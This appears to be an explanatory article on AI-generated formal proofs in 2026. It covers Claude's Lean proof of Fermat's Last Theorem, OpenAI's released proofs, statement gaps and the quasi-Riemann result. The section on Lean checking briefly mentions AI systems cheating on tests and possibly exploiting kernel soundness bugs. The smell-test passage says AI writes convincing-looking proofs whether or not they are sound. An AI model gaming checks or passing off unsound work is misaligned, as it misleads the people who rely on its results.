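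The model, a version of Claude, followed an early exposition of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. In outline, a solution to Fermat's equation would produce an unusual curve, called the Frey curve. Wiles's argument matches this curve with a modular form, a kind of highly symmetric function. By a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, there must then be a matching form in a particular small collection, but that collection is empty, so no solution exists. Buzzard's own project follows a more modern proof, based on later ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare, Taylor and others.

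Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that charted all the statements and their dependencies, much like the liquid team's blueprint. The finished proof has about 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

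Buzzard compiled the code himself, because one of the first things he asks about any AI-written proof is whether it compiles. In his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), he recalls that his own computer quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to Asher's *Formalize everything, now!* (2026), building the proof on a 96-core machine takes about five and a half hours, and a separate check that it proves the intended statement takes another fifteen.

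The proof passed the computer check, and its certification is very strong. The statement is short enough for anyone to read and matches the one already in Mathlib. But hardly anyone had doubted the theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that he was already 99.9% sure of the proof and that most number theorists were 100% sure. Scholze had found 99.9% too low for his own proof. The difference is that many experts had studied Wiles's proof for thirty years and built on it, while perhaps only its authors had read Scholze's in detail.

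Buzzard says the work "tells us essentially nothing" mathematically, because it follows the early literature faithfully. He was still excited about what it shows AI can do. He suspects that some papers in his field rely on results that are only "known to the experts", and he expects machines to expose exactly what each proof assumes.

He also thinks much of his project is still worth doing. He had promised to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, where others can use them, and, perhaps most importantly, to create an interactive document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will do either. The company did publish a written walk-through of its proof, and it agrees that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand.

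### Who learns from a formalization

In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Filippo Nuccio, who worked on the liquid project, describes what happens before anyone writes code. A published proof usually can't go straight into Lean. Its definitions may have the wrong level of generality, its calculations may bury the main idea, or it may repeat an argument several times without anyone having noticed the pattern. Someone has to rethink all this first. Commelin's simplification came from such work, when the team asked which properties of a difficult object the proof actually used.

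Claude's agents also did this kind of work. They wrote the definitions, divided the proof into 29,511 theorems and debated whether the statements were true. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma, but another found a counterexample to it by calculating a case that the first had reasoned about but not calculated. A third worked out why a statement excluded the prime 2. By Avigad's standard, the agents may well have understood parts of the proof. But no people took part in these discussions, so whatever the agents learned stayed in their working notes.

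An episode in Anthropic's timeline shows how far human understanding can lag behind a computer-checked proof. The proof needs a theorem of Barry Mazur, who published two different arguments that might have served. About five hours after the agents had proved what they needed, a human reviewer's remark led Claude to reread the finished statements to work out which argument the proof had followed. It was the 1977 argument, not the better-known one from 1978. The kernel could check the proof without this information, but it is among the first things a number theorist would ask.

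The comparison with Scholze's theorem is not entirely fair, because there was less left to learn about Wiles's proof. People formalizing the same exposition might also have found little new, but they would have understood the proof by the end and could have taught or adapted it. Now that people are not the only ones who can formalize, a formal proof is no longer good evidence that somebody understood the argument.

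Mathematicians can still choose to take part in formalization themselves. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor, an analyst who learned Lean in about ten hours of classes, describes several ways of working. When he only wants to know whether a theorem is correct, he lets an AI system do everything. When he wants to explore how a proof or a field fits together, he guides the definitions and statements and leaves the proofs to the system. He thinks that human-led formalization to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because one has to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it. This is also the slowest option, and full automation has become very tempting. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), Armstrong reports that he formalized his own 145-page paper in about 36 hours.

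### Whether to formalize everything now

The speed of this work has led some people to propose formalizing all known mathematics as soon as possible. Jared Lichtman launched a project with this aim in September 2026 and estimates that it would take about 10 billion lines of Lean. IFP's *The Infinity Project* proposes $112.5 million in public funding to do it within five years, so that anyone could produce and verify a proof.

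In October seven leading members of the Lean community, including Buzzard and Commelin, published a reply, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They share the goal and expect AI to do much of the work, but they object to the hurry. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people use it to do more mathematics. They want to look for generalizations, find connections between fields and improve concepts, and they consider code that nobody can work with useless for this. They think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value, and that a poor formalization of known results is worse than none.

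Their best evidence is about sphere packing in higher dimensions. Early in 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof that a team of people was already working on. The team tried to clean up the company's code, but found this more trouble than starting again and discarded it. They then continued with their own version, still with plenty of help from AI. In *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (2026), Sidharth Hariharan, who worked on that project, distinguishes verifying a result from "canonising" it.

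The Fermat code shows why verified code can be so hard to reuse. To certify the theorem, only the final statement has to match the intended theorem. The kernel checks everything underneath, so the proof can rely on clumsy definitions and narrow lemmas that are hard to use elsewhere. Claude proved the deep theorems of Mazur and Ribet only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem requires, so a number theorist who needs Ribet's theorem in general can't get it from these 13 million lines. Buzzard had sounded more hopeful in September, when he told Anthropic that such code was now robust enough to build on. The agents had built on their own earlier work, but other people would find that much harder.

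Justin Asher, who supports Lichtman's project, concedes the point about the Fermat code but draws the opposite conclusion. He attributes the waste to groups working separately and rebuilding the same foundations in incompatible forms. His example is an AI disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The new argument is short, but it relies on class field theory, which Mathlib lacked. A formal version that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, and a version with no such assumptions took 1.2 million. Asher would rather do this work once, in a public library that has a single definition of each concept and links each formal statement to its source. He expects machines to produce more mathematics than people can read, and thinks the machines will be able to build only on what someone has formalized.

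The two sides therefore want much the same library, and disagree mainly about how much human judgement has to go into it. The rate at which people have built Mathlib supports Asher. Hundreds of people took seven years to build its 2.5 million lines, and at that rate 10 billion lines would take 28,000 years. Avigad and his co-authors can answer that people only have to read the definitions and main statements, not the proofs, but even that is a lot of reading. Buzzard describes an AI-written formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. A mistake in those definitions would create a statement gap, so the quality of the library affects certification as well as understanding.

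It is less clear that a bad library would do the lasting harm that Avigad and his co-authors fear. If AI makes code easy to write, people can discard it and start again, as the sphere-packing team did. Avigad and his co-authors are partly worried about incentives, because they think a rushed effort could discourage good research and disrupt the habits it depends on. Jaffe and Quinn's dead areas are a precedent. Buzzard and the sphere-packing team carried on after an AI system overtook them, but they had already started their projects. It would presumably be harder to get a new grant to formalize a theorem well after a company has announced that the formalization is done.

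The fast side has since produced its own library. In November the company Axiom released a formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on the foundations of modern algebraic geometry. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the 16 million lines of code as a reusable library, with a tag linking each item to the passage it formalizes. This answers the complaint about isolated proofs better than the Fermat code does, because the Stacks Project's human authors had spent two decades choosing definitions and ordering results. By early December the library had been public for only a month, too short a time to tell whether mathematicians will build on it.

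## OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI proofs in 2026

The Kepler, Scholze and Fermat projects all started from proofs that people had written. In August and October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proofs of statements nobody had proved before. When a proof came with Lean code, the code usually appeared before anyone outside the company had studied the argument.

### The August and October releases

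On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments. People then prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model formalized each result in Lean. OpenAI estimated that the text the model generated to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at its public prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reported that the paper ran to 249 pages and that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said a public version of Claude had reproduced roughly half of the results within 24 hours.

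In one of the ten results, the model proved Eugène Ehrhart's conjecture on the largest possible volume, in each dimension, of a convex shape (one without dents) whose centre of gravity is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the maximum is 4.5, the area of the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Another result is about the closest vector problem, which asks for the point of a regular n-dimensional grid nearest to a given target. The model proved that even getting within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest distance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It also disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, that certain infinite groups are completely determined by algebras built from them.

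On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a far larger collection in a public online repository. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, including a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company classed 27% of the 372 as solved in special cases and 63% as fully solved, which is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

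Published figures for how much of the release has Lean code differ because people count different things. Leech and colleagues count problems and report that 42% have a complete formal proof. On Xena, Buzzard counts papers and says that about 45% of the 722 came with some Lean code, which may be incomplete. OpenAI also adds formalizations as it obtains them, so any figure depends on the date of the count.

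By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired fourteen others. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. None of the three papers had Lean code, as one would expect if formal checking works, though three is a small number. Some papers also depend on others in the release. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The model's proof that none can do it for fractions relies on two other new papers in the release, so a mistake in either would leave it incomplete.

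### What "checked in Lean" means

Someone who hears that Lean has checked one of these results may conclude that it is certainly true. Someone who knows that AI systems sometimes cheat on tests may conclude that the check means very little. Buzzard thinks the truth is more subtle, and in his November post on Xena he set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI:

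1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

He had no reason to expect OpenAI's papers to fail these tests, but for many of them nobody had yet run all four.

His example of a bad statement is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The file still compiles because the statement is well formed, so the error would show up only when an attempt to prove it failed.

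Buzzard says that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, with no restrictions, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published whatever formalizations it had ready. Still, a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code checked the main theorem, which would be wrong in roughly one case in eight.

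Whether a proof compiles depends on the version of Lean and Mathlib as well as on the code. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled several AI-written collections with one recent version. In a set of olympiad solutions written for an older version, 67% of the theorems no longer compiled. Buzzard compiles AI-written code in a sandbox because it could in theory delete his files.

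Lean code can compile without proving its headline theorem, because an author can leave a placeholder where a proof should be or assume the hard part as a new axiom. The files OpenAI released in August contain no unproved steps and use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026). OpenAI also included the settings for Comparator, an independent program that tests whether a proof establishes the statement in a separate file.

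The kernel could still contain a mistake. Lean has had a soundness bug, which means it could accept a proof of something false. Buzzard imagines a sceptic objecting that there could well be more, though he doesn't think this makes a Lean check worthless. An AI system trained to get proofs past the kernel might exploit such a bug without anyone intending it. Running the proof through a second, separately written kernel makes this much less likely, because both kernels would need the same weakness. OpenAI enabled this second check for the August proofs.

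Machines can therefore do most of the work of answering the last three questions. Comparing the formal statement with the intended one is harder to automate. Park (2026) warns in *The Wandering Must Continue* that a proof assistant can certify "a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem".

### Finding a statement gap

Statement gaps occur in careful human work too. Kallel and El Louadi take an example from Flyspeck, Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Its theorem bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where π/√18 is Kepler's 74% and the second term goes to zero as r grows. In 2017 a mathematician pointed out that the constant c could be different for each packing, although the intended theorem has one c for all of them. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant". The formal theorem still implies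 that the density of any single packing can't exceed 74% in the limit, but it doesn't establish a radius beyond which no packing exceeds the bound by more than, say, 1%.

A paper can also differ from its formal proof in the middle of the argument. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aryal describes a preprint by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that parts of that paper don't match the Lean code. One estimate requires four extra derivatives in the paper and five in the formal version. If the final formal statement is right, a mismatch like this doesn't weaken the certificate, because Lean's kernel checked the version with five derivatives. It matters more to someone reading the paper to understand the proof, because the paper's argument differs slightly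 from the one the kernel checked.

Mathlib's reviewed definitions reduce the risk, but many subjects need definitions that Mathlib lacks. On Xena, Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that takes over 10,000 lines of additional definitions. A proof can sometimes be evidence that the definitions are right. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. Mathematicians already know what the classification says, so a badly defined group would probably make the formal statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

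That reasoning is much weaker for a new counterexample. If a condition in the formal statement is too loose, an object that isn't really a counterexample may satisfy it, and the proof becomes easier.

### How much people still have to read

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a person would have to read to rule out statement gaps in the August release. OpenAI had put the statements and proofs in separate files. The proofs total 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement about Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long, and a reader with the right background could read it in an afternoon.

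But few people can check the statements, because it requires knowing the field and reading Lean fluently. The statement files contain 218 custom definitions that the reader must compare with the standard ones. The file for the closest vector problem has 40, including definitions of Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and the class NP. The hardness theorem has its intended meaning only if those definitions are correct. OpenAI's records list the code's review status as "agent-reviewed", so the reviewer was apparently another AI system.

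Kallel and El Louadi argue that this kind of reading is now the bottleneck. If the specialists in a subfield can spare *H* hours a month and one audit takes *a* hours, they can audit *H/a* results a month, even if easier proof generation produces many more. They also point out that a referee who worked through a proof line by line used to check the statement along the way, because she couldn't follow the argument without knowing what it was about. When the kernel checks the lines instead, nobody checks the statement as part of that work.

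They go further and argue that no machine could ever do this reading. To compare a formal statement mechanically with an informal question, one would first have to formalize the question, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version was faithful. This rules out a kernel but not a language model, which can read the informal question too. Whether to trust its reading depends on its track record, as with a human referee. Audits may also become much faster, particularly if AI systems use Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, as Kallel and El Louadi recommend.

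Kallel and El Louadi's main example is the response to the Connes result. Within a day of the release, somebody posted a critique claiming that the groups in the counterexample fail one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, others found an apparent error in its group theory, and its text looked machine-written. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi could find no specialist who had publicly read the 223 lines and said what they meant. Some people had settled the question for themselves by asking language models which side was right.

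This is good evidence that hardly anyone was reading the statements, but weaker evidence that certificates can't settle disputes. Kallel and El Louadi say the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel had already checked that the groups satisfy it, and a specialist only had to confirm the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi also acknowledge that they draw a general lesson from two releases by one company. They count bytes and definitions without weighing how difficult each one is.

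### A human audit of the August proofs

Mathematicians read the August papers, though not always the Lean statements. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 written assessments that together cover all ten results, and finds no confirmed error in any of the main theorems.

The most serious reservation concerns Ehrhart's conjecture. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, but another asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify independently. This result also has a Lean proof, so the complaint is less about whether the theorem is true than about whether readers can learn why from the paper.

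One apparent error was the reviewers' mistake. A theorem about playing many copies of a quantum game at once relies on a condition about the average chance of losing a copy, where a bar over a letter marks a loss. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about winning. The reviewers found a plausible flaw in this altered formula, then withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset version.

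The audit is less independent than its title suggests. The Sienickis organized the reviews, contributed to them (including the one with the missing bar) and used AI to help write the summary. Three of the ten results had only one assessment each, and nobody reconstructed all ten proofs in full.

Later research gives further support that doesn't depend on the reviewers. One mathematician raised the factor in the closest vector theorem from n^(1/400) to nearly n^(1/8), or from about 1.04 to about 5.6 in a million dimensions. If the definitions match, this stronger theorem implies OpenAI's. Another mathematician, with help from an OpenAI model, found a different counterexample to Connes's conjecture. It is a single pair of groups, whereas OpenAI's theorem gives infinitely many, but one pair is enough to disprove the conjecture.

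### How AI proofs differ from human ones

A correct proof can still be badly organized, and this is partly measurable. Suppose a proof uses the same ten-step argument three times. The author can write it out each time, or prove it once, name it and cite it. By Aryal's accounting, naming an argument of p steps that the proof uses u times saves space when (u − 1)p is greater than u + 1. Here (u − 1)p is 20 and u + 1 is 4, so naming the argument saves a lot of space. If the proof used it only once, the values would be 0 and 2, and naming it would make the proof longer.

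Aryal randomly sampled 96 of the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's October library, about 36,000 theorems. For each proof, he replaced every intermediate claim with its full argument. He then calculated how much shorter the expanded proof could be if each repeated piece appeared only once, and how much of that reduction the author's intermediate claims had achieved. He did the same for Mathlib, two human research projects and some smaller AI-written collections. Tactics generate long, repetitive stretches of proof that no author can tidy, so he also repeated the comparison using only proofs that don't call automated tactics.

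| Collection | Share of possible compression, all proofs | Without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's October library | 31% | 55% |
| Math, Inc.'s sphere-packing proof | 14% | 33% |

The company whose sphere-packing code a human team had tried to clean up and then discarded has the lowest figure. OpenAI's proofs fall short because they repeat arguments that should be stated once as named claims, and because they name other claims that don't make the proof shorter. Among proofs of at least ten steps, intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of those in Mathlib.

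These percentages describe the expanded proofs that the kernel checks, which people rarely read. The possible savings are usually small, and only about 1% of OpenAI's proofs could have been half as long. Mathlib is a demanding standard because reviewers polish it, and the human research code comes from only two efforts. Aryal counts a repeat only when two pieces are identical, so he misses general lemmas applied to different cases, which often make a proof reusable. About three-quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib occur only once, but such claims can still help a reader by marking a stage of the argument.

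In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied proofs in ordinary language. They asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, citing only definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions. About 40% of the citations by Claude Opus 4.6 were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in Thomas Heath's English edition. The other two models cited these at least as often as Claude.

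In proposition 5.18, for example, Euclid proves that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. He supposes the contrary and reaches a contradiction using three earlier propositions. The AI proof worked everything out from the definition of equal ratios. Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, but this made almost no difference.

Part of the gap arises because Heath's edition often leaves a postulate unstated. About two-thirds of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's argument and differed only in how detailed their citations were. But the models also cited propositions from further back than Euclid did. Li and colleagues suggest that this makes AI proofs harder to follow, though they didn't test any readers. The human proofs also come from a single author, Euclid, who worked in a much simpler setting than current research. The result agrees with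 Aryal's in one respect, since both found that AI proofs use intermediate results less than human proofs do.

### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao (2026) asks what mathematicians want when they try to solve problems. He starts from the simplest answer, solving as many as possible, and corrects it step by step. That goal rewards wrong solutions, so somebody also has to check the solutions. A verified proof may be one that nobody can explain, so somebody has to write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it by working through it, accepting it and using it in their own research. Finally, the result has to find its place in textbooks, often with a better proof than the original. Tao's five stages are therefore generation, verification, exposition, digestion and incorporation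 into standard theory.

Tao argues that in the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others. Somebody who solved a hard problem often developed a technique, a community formed around it, and students learned it. Mathematicians could therefore treat solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the other goals. AI speeds up generation and verification much more than the later stages, so this measure stops working. Tao expects proofs to pile up at each stage, a condition he calls "proof indigestion".

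The October release fits this description well. OpenAI had hundreds of solutions but complete formal proofs for fewer than half of the problems, and it promised that future releases would have better exposition than these papers. One stage could get ahead of another before AI, as when Thurston proved theorems about foliations faster than anyone could absorb them. Tao accepts that the strain on journals and referees is older than AI, but the scale has changed.

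Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. Better writing may not solve this, because he thinks a proof can also be "too slickly written". When a person writes up a hard argument, some of the difficulty stays visible in an unusually careful lemma, an apologetic remark or a change of notation. Readers learn from these signs where to slow down. If a model removes them, every step looks equally easy, and the text becomes pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

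Tao's evidence is mostly his own experience. When he was young, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. But Tao is an unusual reader, and people who gave up on Bourgain's papers might see their difficulty differently. Thurston's difficult papers on foliations seem to have driven people away. Tao's point is more plausible as a claim about where the difficulty in a text lies than as praise for difficulty, since a good expositor can remove the confusion and still warn the reader about the hard step.

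Experienced readers also use the writing to judge whether a proof is sound, which Klowden and Tao (2026) call a smell test in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. A proof with a clear strategy inspires more confidence than a long calculation, because one wrong line is less likely to invalidate it. The test becomes less reliable with AI systems, which learn to produce text that looks like a good proof whether or not it is one. Formal proofs make up for this, but more than half of the problems in the October release initially had no complete formal proof.

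Tao proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete "even if it has been formally verified". The first rule makes sense for journals, which have to ration referees' time. The second seems too strict for someone like Morris Hirsch. For results outside his own field, he wanted only a clear statement and a reason to trust it, so a certified proof may be enough for him even if nobody can explain it.

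Other mathematicians share Tao's concern. Li and colleagues quote an open letter from September in which twenty-five Fields Medalists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

### Explaining AI proofs

Tao expects AI systems to become considerably better at exposition, and some of their writing already satisfies experts. He describes the second batch of First Proof, which tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have never appeared online. Experts refereed the answers for correctness and exposition. On seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

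People have also quickly reworked AI proofs that interest them. When OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, five mathematicians published what they called a digested, human-verified version of the proof the same day. Kallel and El Louadi recount that the five also traced the main ideas to earlier work by other people. After the August release, two teams used the model's method to construct further examples of non-sofic groups, a kind of infinite group not previously known to exist.

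The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a more striking case. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition offers three options, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so each extra variable doubles the work. The running time of cleverer methods grows more slowly, but the hypothesis was that every method must take exponential time. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation with a Lean proof, which The New York Times covered in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Simplifying a proof requires seeing which parts of it matter, so the simpler proofs are good evidence of understanding, at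 least where people did the simplifying themselves.

These examples show that an AI-written proof can be digestible and that a formal proof needn't discourage anyone from looking for a better one. But they all concern problems that many people already cared about. Five experts for each of the 372 problems in the October release would be 1,860 people, and many of those problems belong to fields with far fewer specialists than that.

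Park proposes paying for this work through residencies at mathematical institutes, where people would reconstruct and simplify major machine-made proofs and produce an explanation instead of a publication. OpenAI says it will fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major AI results. Both plans are for major results, so AI systems will probably have to explain the ordinary ones. This could work well, because a reader can ask a model about the step she is stuck on, much as Thurston's colleagues could ask him in person, which she can't do with a printed proof. She would still need a way to tell a good explanation from one that merely reads well.

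## The quasi-Riemann and Riemann proofs of 2026

One paper in OpenAI's October release proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and within two weeks number theorists could explain how the proof worked. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The Lean community certified it within a day, but in early December the explanations written for human readers still left out its central estimate.

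### The hypothesis and its weaker form

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) introduces as a sum that anyone could start by hand:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ...

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that multiplying together 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for every prime p gives the same number, because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. The zeta function is therefore both a sum over all whole numbers and a product over the primes alone, so facts about it are also facts about primes.

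In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) states the hypothesis that every zero in this strip has real part 1/2. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.6 would come with another at 0.4. To prove the hypothesis, it is therefore enough to rule out zeros to the right of the line.

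Each zero adds a wave to the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x, and the wave grows faster if the zero's real part is larger. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the estimate of that number is off by at most 2.2 trillion, or about one part in eight billion.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that the real parts of the zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. OpenAI's model proved this with a bound of 7/8. The error in the prime count therefore grows no faster than roughly x to the power 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly the square root of x. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that gets thinner higher up the strip, so the real parts could still have approached 1. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude raised the share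 of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but this put no new limit on the real parts of the others.

### How the quasi-Riemann proof works

OpenAI's main paper has 199 pages, and a companion paper edited by people reaches the weaker bound of 11/12. The argument uses the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if the square of a prime divides n, and otherwise 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. The sum of μ(n)/nˢ over all positive integers n equals 1/ζ(s), which grows without bound near any zero of the zeta function ζ. If the running total of μ up to x grows no faster than roughly x to the power 7/8, the sum converges for every s with real part above 7/8, so the zeta function has no zeros there.

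This was already known. The hard part is proving that the pluses and minuses keep cancelling. They nearly cancel up to 10, where the running total is −1, but the signs look random, and nobody had found a way to control them well enough.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) outlines how the model did it. The model studied the sum as part of a large family of sums, in which each term also carries a sixth root of 1 (a complex number whose sixth power is 1). It then applied Poisson summation, an identity that trades a sum over numbers for a sum over frequencies. This produced Gauss sums, which add up points on a circle in the complex plane, and the signs of μ merged into them. Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson had shown decades ago that Gauss sums of this kind come from functions with strong symmetries. Those symmetries reduce the problem to one about a simpler family, and mathematicians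 already knew that its terms cancel well on average.

*Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) gives a shorter version of OpenAI's proof. It replaces the number system built from the square root of −3 with the numbers a + bi, so fourth roots of 1 take the place of sixth roots. In this setting, a single identity accounts for the signs. When no square of a prime divides c, multiplying a Gauss sum for c by μ(c) gives another Gauss sum for c, apart from simple factors.

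Ji then estimates one large sum, whose size depends on a number X, in two ways.

1. The symmetries of the Gauss sums show that the whole sum is small.
2. Ji divides the sum into the terms whose extra factor is trivial (always 1) and all the rest. A known theorem says that few members of the family can have zeros far to the right, so the rest is small as well.
3. The trivial terms must therefore be small too, because they are the difference between two small quantities.
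4. Apart from a small error, the trivial terms equal a positive multiple of a weighted running total of Möbius values. That total is therefore small, and this rules out zeros beyond a certain line.

The weakest of these estimates limits the running total to about X to the power 599/600. This saving is tiny, only a factor of ten when X = 10⁶⁰⁰. But any fixed saving in the exponent is enough for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and accepting a larger exponent made the proof shorter.

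None of the proof's main ingredients was new. Xie classes its structure as a combination of known ideas that leans towards being new, and Alexander Dunn, a number theorist at Georgia Tech, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it uses. People probably understood the proof quickly largely because a small community already knew the parts and only had to learn how they fitted together, much as geometers who knew Ricci flow could work through Perelman's papers.

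### What experts did with the quasi-Riemann proof

By 19 October, thirteen days after the release, experts had unpacked the proof, according to Quanta Magazine, which contrasted it with other recent AI proofs. People had already started extending the result. On 12 October, Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, proved a version for every number field, a system made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. The ceiling was 1 − 1/6000, which Thorner and a colleague, Cureton, soon lowered to 1 − 1/32. Two other papers, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), are about lowering the ceiling for the original functions.

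Some researchers needed only certification of the result, not its proof, to use it. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) had relied on a theorem that zeros far to the right are rare. Replacing this with the theorem that there are none improved the paper's main theorem.

Adapting the argument to a new setting, as Ji and Thorner did, would once have been good evidence that somebody understood it, but it is weaker evidence now. An AI system called AxiomProver generated and verified Thorner's proofs, and a GPT model wrote the first draft of Ji's paper, though the idea came from a human. Thorner could at least identify the hardest step, which was formalizing some work by Kazhdan and Patterson on the symmetric functions behind Gauss sums.

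Tao tried more directly to use AI for understanding. On 19 October he posted a sketch of a related proof, which shows that Siegel zeros don't exist. These are hypothetical zeros, extremely close to 1, of relatives of the zeta function. The next day Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposed that people explore such arguments on a problem whose answer they already know, so that they can concentrate on how the methods work. The problem is to show that there are exactly nine number systems of a certain kind in which every number factors into primes in only one way. Decades ago mathematicians ruled out a tenth, and the problem has a well-known connection with Siegel zeros. Tao wanted AI to "enhance the human understanding of mathematics, rather than substitute for it".

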